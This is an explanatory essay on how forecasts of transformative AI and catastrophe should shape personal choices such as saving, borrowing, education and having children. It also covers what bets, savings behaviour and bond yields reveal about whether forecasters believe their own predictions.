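When Kaufman wrote *Personal AI Planning* (2024), he expected serious changes within two to five years. He took this into account at work, where he helps build a system for detecting new pathogens, but mostly ignored it outside work. He booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, saved for retirement, and looked at past returns and utility prices when deciding to buy more solar panels but not a heat pump.

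He argued that if AI becomes extremely capable, everyone will probably end up rich or dead, whatever he does with his money. He thought his choices would matter most if AI turns out to be only about as transformative as the internet, so he planned for that case.

This is right about only some decisions. Suppose a family has already set aside $20,000 to cut its future energy bills and is choosing between solar panels and a heat pump. Both pay off in the same futures, so the chance of those futures doesn't affect which is better. But it does affect whether the family should set aside the $20,000 at all, because it could spend the money on a holiday this summer instead.

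Preparing costs something in every future, because people pay before they find out which future they will get. Say that it costs 1 now and brings a benefit B in an ordinary future, which has probability q, and nothing in any other future. It is worth doing on average only if

q · B > 1

The benefit has to be more than about 1.1 times the cost at q = 0.9, more than twice the cost at q = 0.5, and more than ten times the cost at q = 0.1. The more likely the extreme futures are, the lower q is, so they still affect the decision, contrary to what Kaufman's argument suggests.

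The table shows the average return on each dollar for three kinds of preparation. The degree is the earlier example, in which two more years of study cost $100,000 and add $800,000 to lifetime pay. The other two examples are made up. The solar panels cost $20,000 and save $50,000 on electricity, and the roof repair costs $500 and prevents $10,000 of damage.

| Preparation | Return per dollar in an ordinary future | Average at q = 0.9 | Average at q = 0.5 | Average at q = 0.1 |
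|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | $2.50 | $2.25 | $1.25 | $0.25 |
| Finishing a degree | $8.00 | $7.20 | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| Repairing the roof | $20.00 | $18.00 | $10.00 | $2.00 |

At q = 0.1, only the roof repair is worth the money. The averages are slightly too low because they exclude any benefit that comes before AI changes everything, such as the money solar panels save from the start.

Kaufman partly accepted this point. He wrote later in the same post that buying the solar panels was plausibly a mistake, and that he might have done better to keep the money in investments he could still draw on. He made another exception for his health. He was a bit more willing to put up with trouble in his wrists and other joints, rather than have treatment that hurts now and helps later, because medicine might soon improve a lot. He also thought AI was undervalued in the stock market, but he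 hadn't invested on that basis because picking the winners is difficult.

The formula leaves out two benefits of preparing. The first is that savings matter even more than usual in the capital-dominated future. Suppose each dollar saved is worth 5 in an ordinary future with a probability of 0.1, and 10 in a capital-dominated future with a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so saving is worthwhile even though the ordinary future alone wouldn't justify it. The second benefit was raised by a reader, who told Kaufman that a person's health, money and power at some crucial moment could affect whether they live for the next million years, but admitted to not living by this idea.

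The calculation also leaves out the peace of mind that Mowshowitz describes, which a person gets now, whatever the value of q. If it offsets 30% of the cost, then at q = 0.1 the benefit in an ordinary future has to be only 7 times the cost instead of 10.

Kaufman's advice has since changed. In *AI Tweets* (August 2026), he wrote that most people should plan for one to three more years in which they can contribute productively, but shouldn't live in a way that leaves them destitute if it takes longer. This is roughly what the formula recommends when q falls. If an ordinary future is unlikely, it isn't worth saving the extra money that would make an ordinary retirement comfortable, but the first few thousand dollars are still worth saving because they can keep a person out of poverty, which makes B very large.

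### The record of failed predictions

People have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares fear of AI to the more than 200 public predictions of an apocalypse listed on Wikipedia. Singularity Weblog's *Irrational Certainty* raised the same comparison on 21 May 2011, the day the preacher Harold Camping had set for the Rapture.

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures. After 200 failed predictions, the chance that the next one comes true would be about 0.5%.

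That number is much less informative than it looks. Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so a list of such predictions can contain only failures. Many of the entries are religious prophecies, and their failure is weak evidence about a forecast based on studying AI systems.

Technological scares are a better comparison. Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now* mentions the Y2K computer bug and the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. But programmers acted on the Y2K warning, spending years fixing software before 2000. And the physicists who studied the collider's safety mostly thought it was safe, whereas some of the most prominent AI researchers are warning about AI.

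The failed forecast most like those about AI is probably one by the scientist Heinz von Foerster. Alexander (2019) describes in *1960* how von Foerster's equations put the end of the world in 2026. In his model, more people produced more technology, which supported still more people, until growth became infinite. Population growth slowed in the 1960s, so the model failed decades before its deadline. AI timelines also depend on trends that could break. However, Alexander adds that AI could revive the old trend by making it possible to turn money into researchers.

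An essay on the EA Forum argues that AI shouldn't change people's life plans very much, because forecasters have a poor record. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, then divides that by five because complicated arguments about the distant future so often fail. The resulting 2% is closer to the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash (about 1%) than to the risk of dying of cancer (about 14%), and people don't give up on having children because of either.

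Dividing the forecast by five needs its own justification. Suppose someone who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 1% hears a forecast of 50%. If they settle on 10%, they are giving the forecaster only about an 18% chance of being right. That much doubt may be reasonable, but it should depend on who the forecaster is and what evidence they have. The same scepticism should apply to confident predictions that AI will change very little.

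One reader of the essay expected an argument that people shouldn't change their plans much even if the risk is high, and was confused when the writer argued that the risk is low. The essay therefore doesn't help someone who has considered the record of failed predictions and still puts the risk at 50%. It also deals only with catastrophe, so a student who worries that AI will take their future job can't take comfort from learning that 200 predictions of the end of the world were wrong.

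### Forecasts that come from friends

A forecast that a person got from the people around them may be less reliable than it feels. Mowshowitz warns readers not to be like "past Cate Hall". By his account, Hall once acted on confident beliefs about the near future that didn't come true, and later said publicly that she had been very wrong. She readily admits that the positions made little physical sense. Mowshowitz saw some of this himself, and reports that Astrid Wilde knows of dozens of similar cases.

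He blames a local *information cascade*, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and their adopting it then helps persuade the next person. Nobody seems to have counted the people who heard the same claims at the time and carried on as before.

Treating opinions from a shared source as independent can change a forecast a lot. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that catastrophe is near, then hears five friends say that it is. If the friends reached this view independently, and each opinion doubles the odds, the probability rises to 63%. If all five got the idea from the same podcast, their opinions should double the odds only once, raising the probability to just under 10%.

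Many people heard the same warning at once when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. The extra views make a person more likely to hear the warning from several friends, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

Surveys and forecasting sites don't entirely solve this problem. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* noticed that AI safety people often cited Metaculus's January 2027 date for "weakly general AI" as evidence of what experts believe. But anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and many of its users have probably read the same AI safety writers. By July 2026, the date listed on Metaculus had moved to August 2028.

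People can also have social reasons to claim short timelines. A reader commenting on *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* suspected that many of Ozy's interviewees were under strong pressure to tell others, and themselves, that their timelines were short. Even a sincere estimate may have little reasoning behind it. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an employee of an AI safety organisation admits having held a p(doom) of 5 to 15% "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way".

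A forecast can spread through a group of friends and still be right. *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* largely summarizes opinions that Andrew Critch, the founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, had stated confidently to the writer. Between 2016 and 2018, the writer's timeline shortened from 25 to 100 years to "ten years seems plausible". Ten years from 2018 is 2028, which is close to the middle of the AI Futures Project's current range.

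Mowshowitz advises people to work out their own view before they make a major decision based on what they expect from AI. Most people can't judge the technical arguments well, and their own forecasts may be worse than an expert's. But they can ask each friend where a forecast came from, and if several people are repeating one source, count them as one opinion.

### Which choices are hardest to undo?

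Being wrong about AI matters much more for some decisions than for others. Suppose acting on a forecast brings a gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong. The person should act only if they are more confident in the forecast than

L / (L + G)

If the loss is a tenth of the gain, a person needs 9% confidence in the forecast. They need 50% if the loss equals the gain, and 91% if it is ten times the gain. The loss is small for choices that are easy to undo, because a person can reverse them once the forecast starts to look wrong.

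The table ranks several choices from easiest to hardest to undo, using earlier examples where available. The order is approximate and would differ for some people.

| Choice | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|
| Giving up an unproven supplement | Buying it again |
| Taking a year's leave from university | About $20,000 |
| Changing careers | A job search, and perhaps lower pay for some years |
| Saving nothing for ten years | About $126,000, for someone who would have saved $10,000 a year |
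| Borrowing heavily with no plan to repay | Years of repayments, or bankruptcy |
| Dropping out for good | Getting readmitted, or losing up to $700,000 |
| Putting off a first child from 35 to 38 | Fertility treatment, which makes up for only part of the lost chance |
| Missing most of a child's early years | Nothing can undo it |

Some decisions based on a wrong forecast are harder to reverse than others. Two people might both believe in 2026 that AI will end the world by 2036. If they are wrong, the one who stopped saving at 30 has to catch up at 40, which is painful but possible. The other, who decided at 35 not to have the child she wanted, probably can't have one at 45.

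Debt is riskier than not saving because other people decide when to collect it. Mowshowitz asks readers who want to borrow until 2033 what they intend to do if the world hasn't ended by then. If they mean to repay the loan, they have to start preparing now, which leaves them little extra to spend. Borrowing without a plan to repay requires extreme confidence about the date. He makes an exception for mortgages.

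Savings are unusually flexible, so Mowshowitz prefers to talk about building up assets instead of saving for retirement. One participant in the discussion of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* wants money mainly to be free to stop working. They would rather reach that point a few days sooner than buy most things that are supposed to improve their life in 2026. Someone who saves for this reason could benefit well before old age.

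The benefit of being able to change your mind later is called *option value*. Keeping it isn't always worth the sacrifice, and waiting doesn't always preserve it. A student who takes a year's leave can still finish the degree, but putting off having a child gradually removes that option. Parenthood is also irreversible, so anyone who fears that AI could make the child's life terrible can't treat having a child as the safe choice.

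### The case against hedging

An ordinary future will always have some chance of happening, so a person can always use it as an excuse to change nothing. Someone who is really hedging should prepare less for the ordinary future as q falls. They should buy the solar panels in the example at q = 0.9 but not at q = 0.1. If they make the same choices at both values, they are ignoring the forecast. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often made a similar complaint about people who predict doom without changing how they live, and *You can't really bet on doom* concedes that the complaint has some merit.

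Doing what everyone else does is also a bet. An ordinary pension plan makes most sense if q is close to 1, whether or not the saver has thought about it. A person who saves $15,000 a year for ten years and then dies in a catastrophe has given up $150,000 that they could have donated or spent on time with their family.

The standard plan may not be a good one even in an ordinary future. Mowshowitz thinks several more decades without important change are rather unlikely, even if AI doesn't matter much. He also thinks conventional career planning was already poor, because people put too little emphasis on starting businesses, owning shares in them and developing skills.

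In February 2025, VictorW, a commenter on *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, argued that "99% business as usual" for several years would be good enough for most people. Even if AI could do nearly all fully remote jobs in six to eight years, he expected it to take another 5 to 20 years to displace most workers. But that adds up to 11 to 28 years, which is a short time for a 25-year-old saving for a pension, and people in remote jobs could lose them much sooner. He also wrote this before the forecast dates moved closer in 2026.

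People can pick up the habit of dismissing a danger from those around them as easily as they can pick up a belief in it. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, the Londoner who heard about the alignment researcher's workplace at a party also remembers early 2020, when an accomplished government economist at work was sure that people were overreacting to a virus in China, just as they had with SARS. Several colleagues agreed. The Londoner had a half-formed thought that even a small chance of a big pandemic might justify a strong reaction, because underreacting would do much more harm than overreacting, but kept quiet and felt a little reassured. A few weeks later, a housemate who spent a lot of time on rationality forums was carrying crates of canned food to his room.

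This is one warning that came true, and people tend to remember those. It is still a good example of how to act on a frightening forecast, because the housemate could have eaten the food even without a pandemic. Someone who sold their home in January 2020 because they expected civilisation to collapse would have regretted it, even though the pandemic came.

A person who worries that their caution is just an excuse can decide in advance what would change their mind. Kokotajlo, for example, thinks it more likely than not that AI companies will no longer need human programmers by the end of 2028. A saver might resolve to halve their pension contributions if that happens and to keep paying the full amount if it doesn't. The test may be a bad one, but the saver will at least have to act on the result.

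## What do people's choices reveal about whether they believe their forecasts?

Critics of people who predict AI catastrophe often judge them by what they do with their money. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He thinks that if they took their own view seriously, "they obviously would so borrow." Milder critics ask why they still save, or why they haven't spent what they have.

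Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what people want and believe from what they choose. This inference easily goes wrong here, because a person's debts and savings also depend on who will lend to them, what they would buy and who relies on them.

### Would a sincere pessimist borrow?

Borrowing helps a pessimist only if catastrophe comes before the money is due. In 2023, Mowshowitz applied this point to Yudkowsky's view, which he summarised as the belief that AGI could come very soon, is bound to come by 2050 unless civilisation collapses, and will almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who believes all of that could still be alive when a ten-year loan is due.

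The two-period model from the discussion of saving can show how much a pessimist should borrow. Suppose a person has the same income in this decade and the next, and can borrow at 5% a year above inflation. Each dollar they borrow now then costs them $1.63 ten years later. If s is their chance of reaching the next decade and g is their risk aversion, the best amount to borrow, x, as a share of income, satisfies

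(1 + x)^(−g) = 1.63 · s · (1 − 1.63x)^(−g)

| Chance of catastrophe before repayment | Extra spending now, g = 1 | Extra spending now, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 50% | 8% of income | 4% of income |
| 90% | 47% of income | 29% of income |

Anyone who puts the risk below about 39% shouldn't borrow at all on these terms. Someone who puts it at 50% should borrow only enough to live slightly better. Only the person who puts it at 90% should borrow massively, roughly as Caplan describes, and with g = 1 they would have to live on a quarter of their income if the world survived.

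Real lenders offer worse terms than those in the model. They want monthly payments from the start, and they charge more when the borrower has no house to pledge. A $50,000 personal loan at 12% over five years costs about $1,110 a month. If catastrophe comes after two years, the borrower has already paid nearly $27,000, and if it comes after five, they have repaid the whole loan with interest. Mowshowitz considers the ability to borrow a limited resource and thinks good ways to borrow are even scarcer.

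The case for borrowing also depends on what the money buys. Extra holidays and restaurant meals lose their appeal fairly quickly, which is an assumption of the model, but donations that lower the risk might not. Mowshowitz agrees that the case for debt would be stronger if there were a good way to change the outcome by spending now, though he doesn't see critics making that argument. It would be the best version of their challenge, since a person who thinks catastrophe is near and that donations do a lot to prevent it should explain why they aren't borrowing to donate. One reasonable answer is that they want to stay solvent in case a better opportunity to help comes along.

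If a borrower turned out to be wrong, other people would suffer too, such as the family of a parent who goes bankrupt. Borrowing with no plan to repay if the world survives also deceives the lender, and some pessimists are too honest to do that.

The challenge is much stronger against people who claim to be certain. Mowshowitz thinks that if someone says the world is definitely ending very soon, it is fair to check whether they act like it. If they say it might end and nobody knows when, a lot of normal behaviour still makes sense, and the same check becomes a gotcha. He adds that people need far less certainty to campaign about a danger, or to spend their career on it, than to take on debt because of it.

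A single ordinary choice is weak evidence that someone's forecast is insincere, but never changing any plans is stronger evidence. Suppose someone says they are sure everyone will be dead by 2029, then picks a job for its pension, starts a six-year degree and buys a 20-year bond. Neither credit nor family duties would explain all three choices.

### How much does one choice show?

The strength of the evidence depends on how differently sincere and insincere people behave. As an illustration, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a forecaster does or doesn't mean what they say. Suppose also that 80% of sincere forecasters save for retirement, as do 95% of insincere ones. If the observer learns that the forecaster saves, the probability of sincerity becomes

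0.5 · 0.80 / (0.5 · 0.80 + 0.5 · 0.95) = 46%

Seeing the forecaster save hardly changes the observer's mind about whether the forecaster is sincere. But if the forecaster doesn't save, the probability that they are sincere rises to 80%, because few insincere people would go without saving.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. All the percentages of savers are made up.

| What the forecaster claims | Sincere people who save | Insincere people who save | Chance of sincerity if they save | Chance of sincerity if they don't |
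|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk within a decade | 94% | 95% | 50% | 55% |
| Even odds within a decade | 80% | 95% | 46% | 80% |
| Certain death within a year | 10% | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| Even odds, in a group that looks down on pensions | 60% | 70% | 46% | 57% |

The top row fits forecasts such as Hubinger's, under which saving is sensible anyway. The bottom row could describe the alignment researcher's workplace, where supposedly nobody paid more than the minimum into a pension. If colleagues treat paying into a pension as a sign that someone hasn't understood the problem, people who don't share the forecast may skip theirs to fit in.

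Not saving is better evidence of belief when it is a *costly signal*, an act that would be expensive for someone who didn't hold the belief. Skipping a $10,000 contribution every year for ten years leaves a person's savings about $126,000 lower. That is less than four months' pay for someone earning $400,000 a year, but more than two years' pay for someone earning $60,000. Soares's decade without pension contributions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how rich he is. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is stronger evidence of sincere concern, because it put most of his family's wealth at risk. So, to a lesser extent, is Coxon's resignation before his equity vested.

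Public sacrifices can also bring rewards. A researcher who says on a podcast that they have no pension gets attention for their cause, and possibly some admiration. A cleaner test would privately offer people an amount of money that depends on what they believe.

### A private test before a predicted apocalypse

Economists ran such a test on followers of Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher who predicted the Rapture for 21 May 2011. His followers expected that God would take the saved to heaven that day, that everyone else would suffer on Earth until October, and that money would be worthless to both groups.

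For *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda on two Sundays shortly before the date. They offered people a choice between a $5 cheque they could cash immediately and a larger one they could cash four weeks later, after the predicted Rapture. For comparison, they made the same offer at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ's return, but most of them saw nothing special about 21 May.

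Each person looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. One or more coin tosses then decided whether the choice would count. If it did, the researchers drew a ball. If the person had circled the amount on it, they got that amount four weeks later. Otherwise, they got $5 immediately. Nobody could do better by lying, because circling an amount affected only whether they would get it if it was drawn, not how large it was.

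| | Camping's followers | Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 23 | 29 |
| Median smallest amount accepted in four weeks | $500 | $7 |
| Average smallest amount accepted | $487 | about $20 |

Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred $5 now to any amount up to $500 later, and the researchers recorded $500 as the amount these people would need to wait. One person would have waited for $200. If the followers were otherwise as patient as the typical Adventist, those who refused $500 must have been at least 98.6% sure of the Rapture.

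The researchers gave some people a 50% chance that their choice would count and others only 6%, to test whether belief weakened when acting on it cost more. The odds made no visible difference. But by the researchers' figures, a follower who secretly expected to be alive in June gave up only about $37 on average at the higher chance, and less than $5 at the lower one. Some people might pay that to stay true to themselves or to God, even in private. The researchers wanted to offer far more than $500, but their ethics board thought larger sums could be coercive.

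The sample was also small, and about half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some refused because taking part seemed like gambling or working on the Sabbath. They were probably the stricter believers, so their absence is unlikely to explain the result. A peer-reviewed journal later published the study as *The economics of faith* (2016). The researchers knew of no earlier study that had paid people to reveal their religious beliefs.

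Evidence that people believe a forecast isn't evidence that the forecast is true. Camping's followers passed a fairly demanding test of sincerity, and they were wrong. After 21 May passed, members of an online forum kept proposing new dates, each usually within a day of the last, until Camping announced on 23 May that a spiritual judgment had taken place.

The test wouldn't work on most AI forecasters, because they don't predict a date. Someone who expects a 50% risk per decade sees only about a 0.5% risk in the next four weeks, so they should need only $5.03 then to give up $5 now. To detect their belief, the researchers would need to offer payments years apart.

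### Betting on the end of the world

Caplan and Yudkowsky made a deal of roughly this kind in January 2017. A pessimist can't collect after winning a bet on human extinction, so they had the optimist pay first. Caplan (2017) gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hadn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended as long as biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. If either man dies in the meantime, his heirs take over his side.

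Financially, the deal is a loan. Money doubles in 13 years at a return of 5.5% a year, so Caplan described the deal as primarily a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner commented that apart from its role in public debate, it was "really just a loan". Other commenters noted that Caplan was also relying on both men to remember the debt and on Yudkowsky to be able to repay it.

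The bet is a loan, so it reveals less about Yudkowsky's forecast than it seems to. If the world ends, he won't have to repay a bank either. So whatever he thinks of AI, he should take the bet for the money only if nobody will lend to him more cheaply. If he has savings that earn less than 5.5%, he would do better to spend them. A mortgage at 6.5% costs only about 3.4% a year after 3% inflation, so a homeowner could often get better terms from a bank than from Caplan.

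Yudkowsky gave a different reason for the bet. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on a Go match and on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had a perfect public betting record, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030. Another commenter thought $100 was too small to signal anything.

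Nobody else accepted Caplan's terms until 2026, when he paid $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. With less than four years to run, the loan now costs at least 19% a year, well above what many people with good credit would pay a bank. Accepting it makes little financial sense for anyone who can borrow elsewhere, but it makes more sense as a way to show publicly that one is serious.

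A pessimist called Greg Colbourn, apparently the same person, had made a much bigger bet on an effective altruism forum in 2024. The other party, who put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million, gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, which Colbourn supports. Colbourn owes twice that, adjusted for inflation, if he or an heir is alive at the end of 2027. He wrote that a smaller sum wouldn't have had the same impact. He came close to doing what the debt argument implies he should, because he took on a large debt at a high rate and put the money toward something he thinks could lower the risk.

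### What do interest rates reveal?

If many investors expected extinction, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea to ask whether financial markets expect transformative AI. The essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later became a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It starts from a standard equation:

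r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might die. The growth rate is g (which stood for risk aversion in the saving model), and σ measures how strongly people want to keep their spending steady over time.

Expecting catastrophe raises ρ, the rate at which people discount the future. If everybody expected a constant 50% risk per decade, the real interest rate would be about 6.9 percentage points higher. Interest rates also rise with g, the expected growth rate, because people who expect to be rich soon want to spend some of that money now and need a higher return to persuade them to save. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

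At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues compared this with a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year and a 15% chance of killing everyone if it does. The model gave a 30-year rate of 2.8% without such AI and 5.9% with Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when it will arrive. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points, and a 50% chance within ten years would have added 6.5. They concluded that investors were rejecting timelines to transformative AI of less than ten years.

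To check whether interest rates track growth in practice, they looked at inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the samples go back only a few decades and the growth periods overlap, so there are far fewer independent observations than points on their graphs.

They found almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. Their best evidence was that people who expect to live longer save more. In Malawi, for instance, people saved more and spent more on education after an AIDS treatment became available. The nuclear fear studies described earlier are consistent with this, but they consider those studies severely limited.

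The equation leaves out several things. People who fear a disaster they might survive may save more as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mostly brings new goods, such as treatments that nobody can buy yet, people may want to save for them instead of spending early.

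A forum commenter doubted that people who expect doom behave as the equation assumes. A card player in a losing position does best to assume that a helpful card may still come, and to play for that case. People may likewise plan for the futures in which planning matters. If so, investors could believe in a serious risk of extinction without moving interest rates much.

Low rates don't show that people like Soares are insincere, either. Bond prices reflect the views of people with a lot of money, hardly any of whom have worked on AI safety, so the two groups may just disagree. Chow and colleagues advise readers who disagree with the market to bet on rising rates, or to borrow while rates are low and fund AI safety work. They mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds. Such a bet lets someone act on a forecast without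 giving up a pension.

A bet on higher interest rates might fail because a sudden catastrophe could come before other investors notice the danger. Borrowing doesn't depend on their noticing, but the borrower still has to repay if no catastrophe comes.

### Bonds and new AI models

The rates in that essay predate GPT-4. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at how bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the return an investor gets by buying it at today's price. If a new model convinced investors that transformative AI was closer, yields should have risen.

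Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and compared the changes. For bonds of 10 to 30 years, only 2 to 3% of the sets had a drop or rise as large as the real one. With windows of five days on either side, the result was no longer statistically significant.

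In the paper's model, the average AI release made investors expect slower growth, lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.13 percentage points, or both. The extreme outcome could be extinction ("doom") or an end to scarcity ("bliss"). Bond prices can't show which one investors had in mind, because money would be useless after either.

The releases are also bunched together. Three fell within five weeks in November and December 2023, when long-term yields dropped by roughly a percentage point, largely because investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. The windows around those releases overlap, so the average counts parts of that drop more than once. Andrews and Farboodi got similar results with medians, which makes it less likely that a few dates explain the whole result.

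*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up paper, gives a stronger reason for doubt. It calculates that the original finding implies yields fell by a cumulative 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average yield of about 4.25%. It also examines releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the median open release. When open and closed releases are combined, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may think open and closed models have different consequences, but it is at least as plausible that the bond market was mostly reacting to other news.

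### When beliefs change and hiring doesn't

An experiment with German tax advisers shows that looking at only one kind of behaviour can be misleading. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed 1,736 advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. It asked them how much of the work in four tax occupations a computer could already do, then showed a random selection of them a government research institute's estimates. Nearly all the advisers had guessed lower than the institute, which put the figures at 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

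Advisers who saw all four estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. But their hiring and firing plans for the next three years didn't noticeably change, and neither did the number of jobs they advertised. Someone who looked only at hiring might conclude that they hadn't believed the figures.

Other answers suggest that they had. Brüll and colleagues estimate that the change in beliefs raised expected revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points and expected profit growth by 2.6. It also raised the share of firms planning to train their staff by about 5 points, from 76%. Expected wage growth rose by only 0.3 points.

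The advisers had good reasons to keep hiring. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and some advisers said that clients want to talk to a person. The law fixes many of their fees, so a firm whose clerks work faster can earn more by serving more clients. Also, even if a computer can do a task, a firm may not use one for it soon.

Someone who forecasts AI catastrophe may act on the forecast in ways a critic overlooks. They might keep their pension but turn down a long training course. They might also own shares in AI companies because, as Chen shows, these can partly insure people against losing their income to AI. Before calling someone a hypocrite, a critic should work out which choices that person's forecast would change.

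### Four reasons for a gap between word and deed

A person who acts as if their forecast were false may be insincere, though there are other possible explanations. They might say the world is likely to end because it impresses their friends, raises money or makes their work seem important. If so, their forecast should become milder when they give it anonymously, or privately with money at stake. Researchers could test this by offering a private choice between payments years apart, as long as they also asked whether the person expects abundance, which would make later money worthless too.

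A second person may believe the forecast without feeling it. Mowshowitz thinks many people keep what they know about AI separate from the rest of their thinking and live as if the risk didn't exist. He considers this better than many ways of overreacting. Such a person would give the same forecast in private, but a frightening news story might change their behaviour without changing their estimate. Asking them to work through what the forecast means for their pension or degree might also change their behaviour.

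Weak-willed people already know what they think they should do, but don't do it. They may have meant for two years to move money out of a retirement account and never filled in the form. If an employer let people change their contributions with one click, weak-willed people would use the option, while insincere people would have no reason to. Weak-willed people would also tend to regret their inaction, unlike people who had chosen to hedge.

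A person who is hedging rationally would keep up preparations that would be very valuable in an ordinary future, drop those that would be only slightly worthwhile, and adjust as their forecast changes. They could usually explain in advance what would make them stop saving. But these adjustments may be too small for an outsider to notice. In the earlier example with a pension worth 20% of income, a cautious saver whose chance of reaching retirement falls from 69% to 50% should cut their saving only from 24% of income to 20%.

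To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and record their income, wealth, debts, dependants and forecasts, including dates and separate probabilities for catastrophe and abundance. The best time to watch is when forecast dates move closer, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2026. A hedger who accepts the new dates should change some plans within months, while someone who merely repeats what their friends say should change only the forecast they state.
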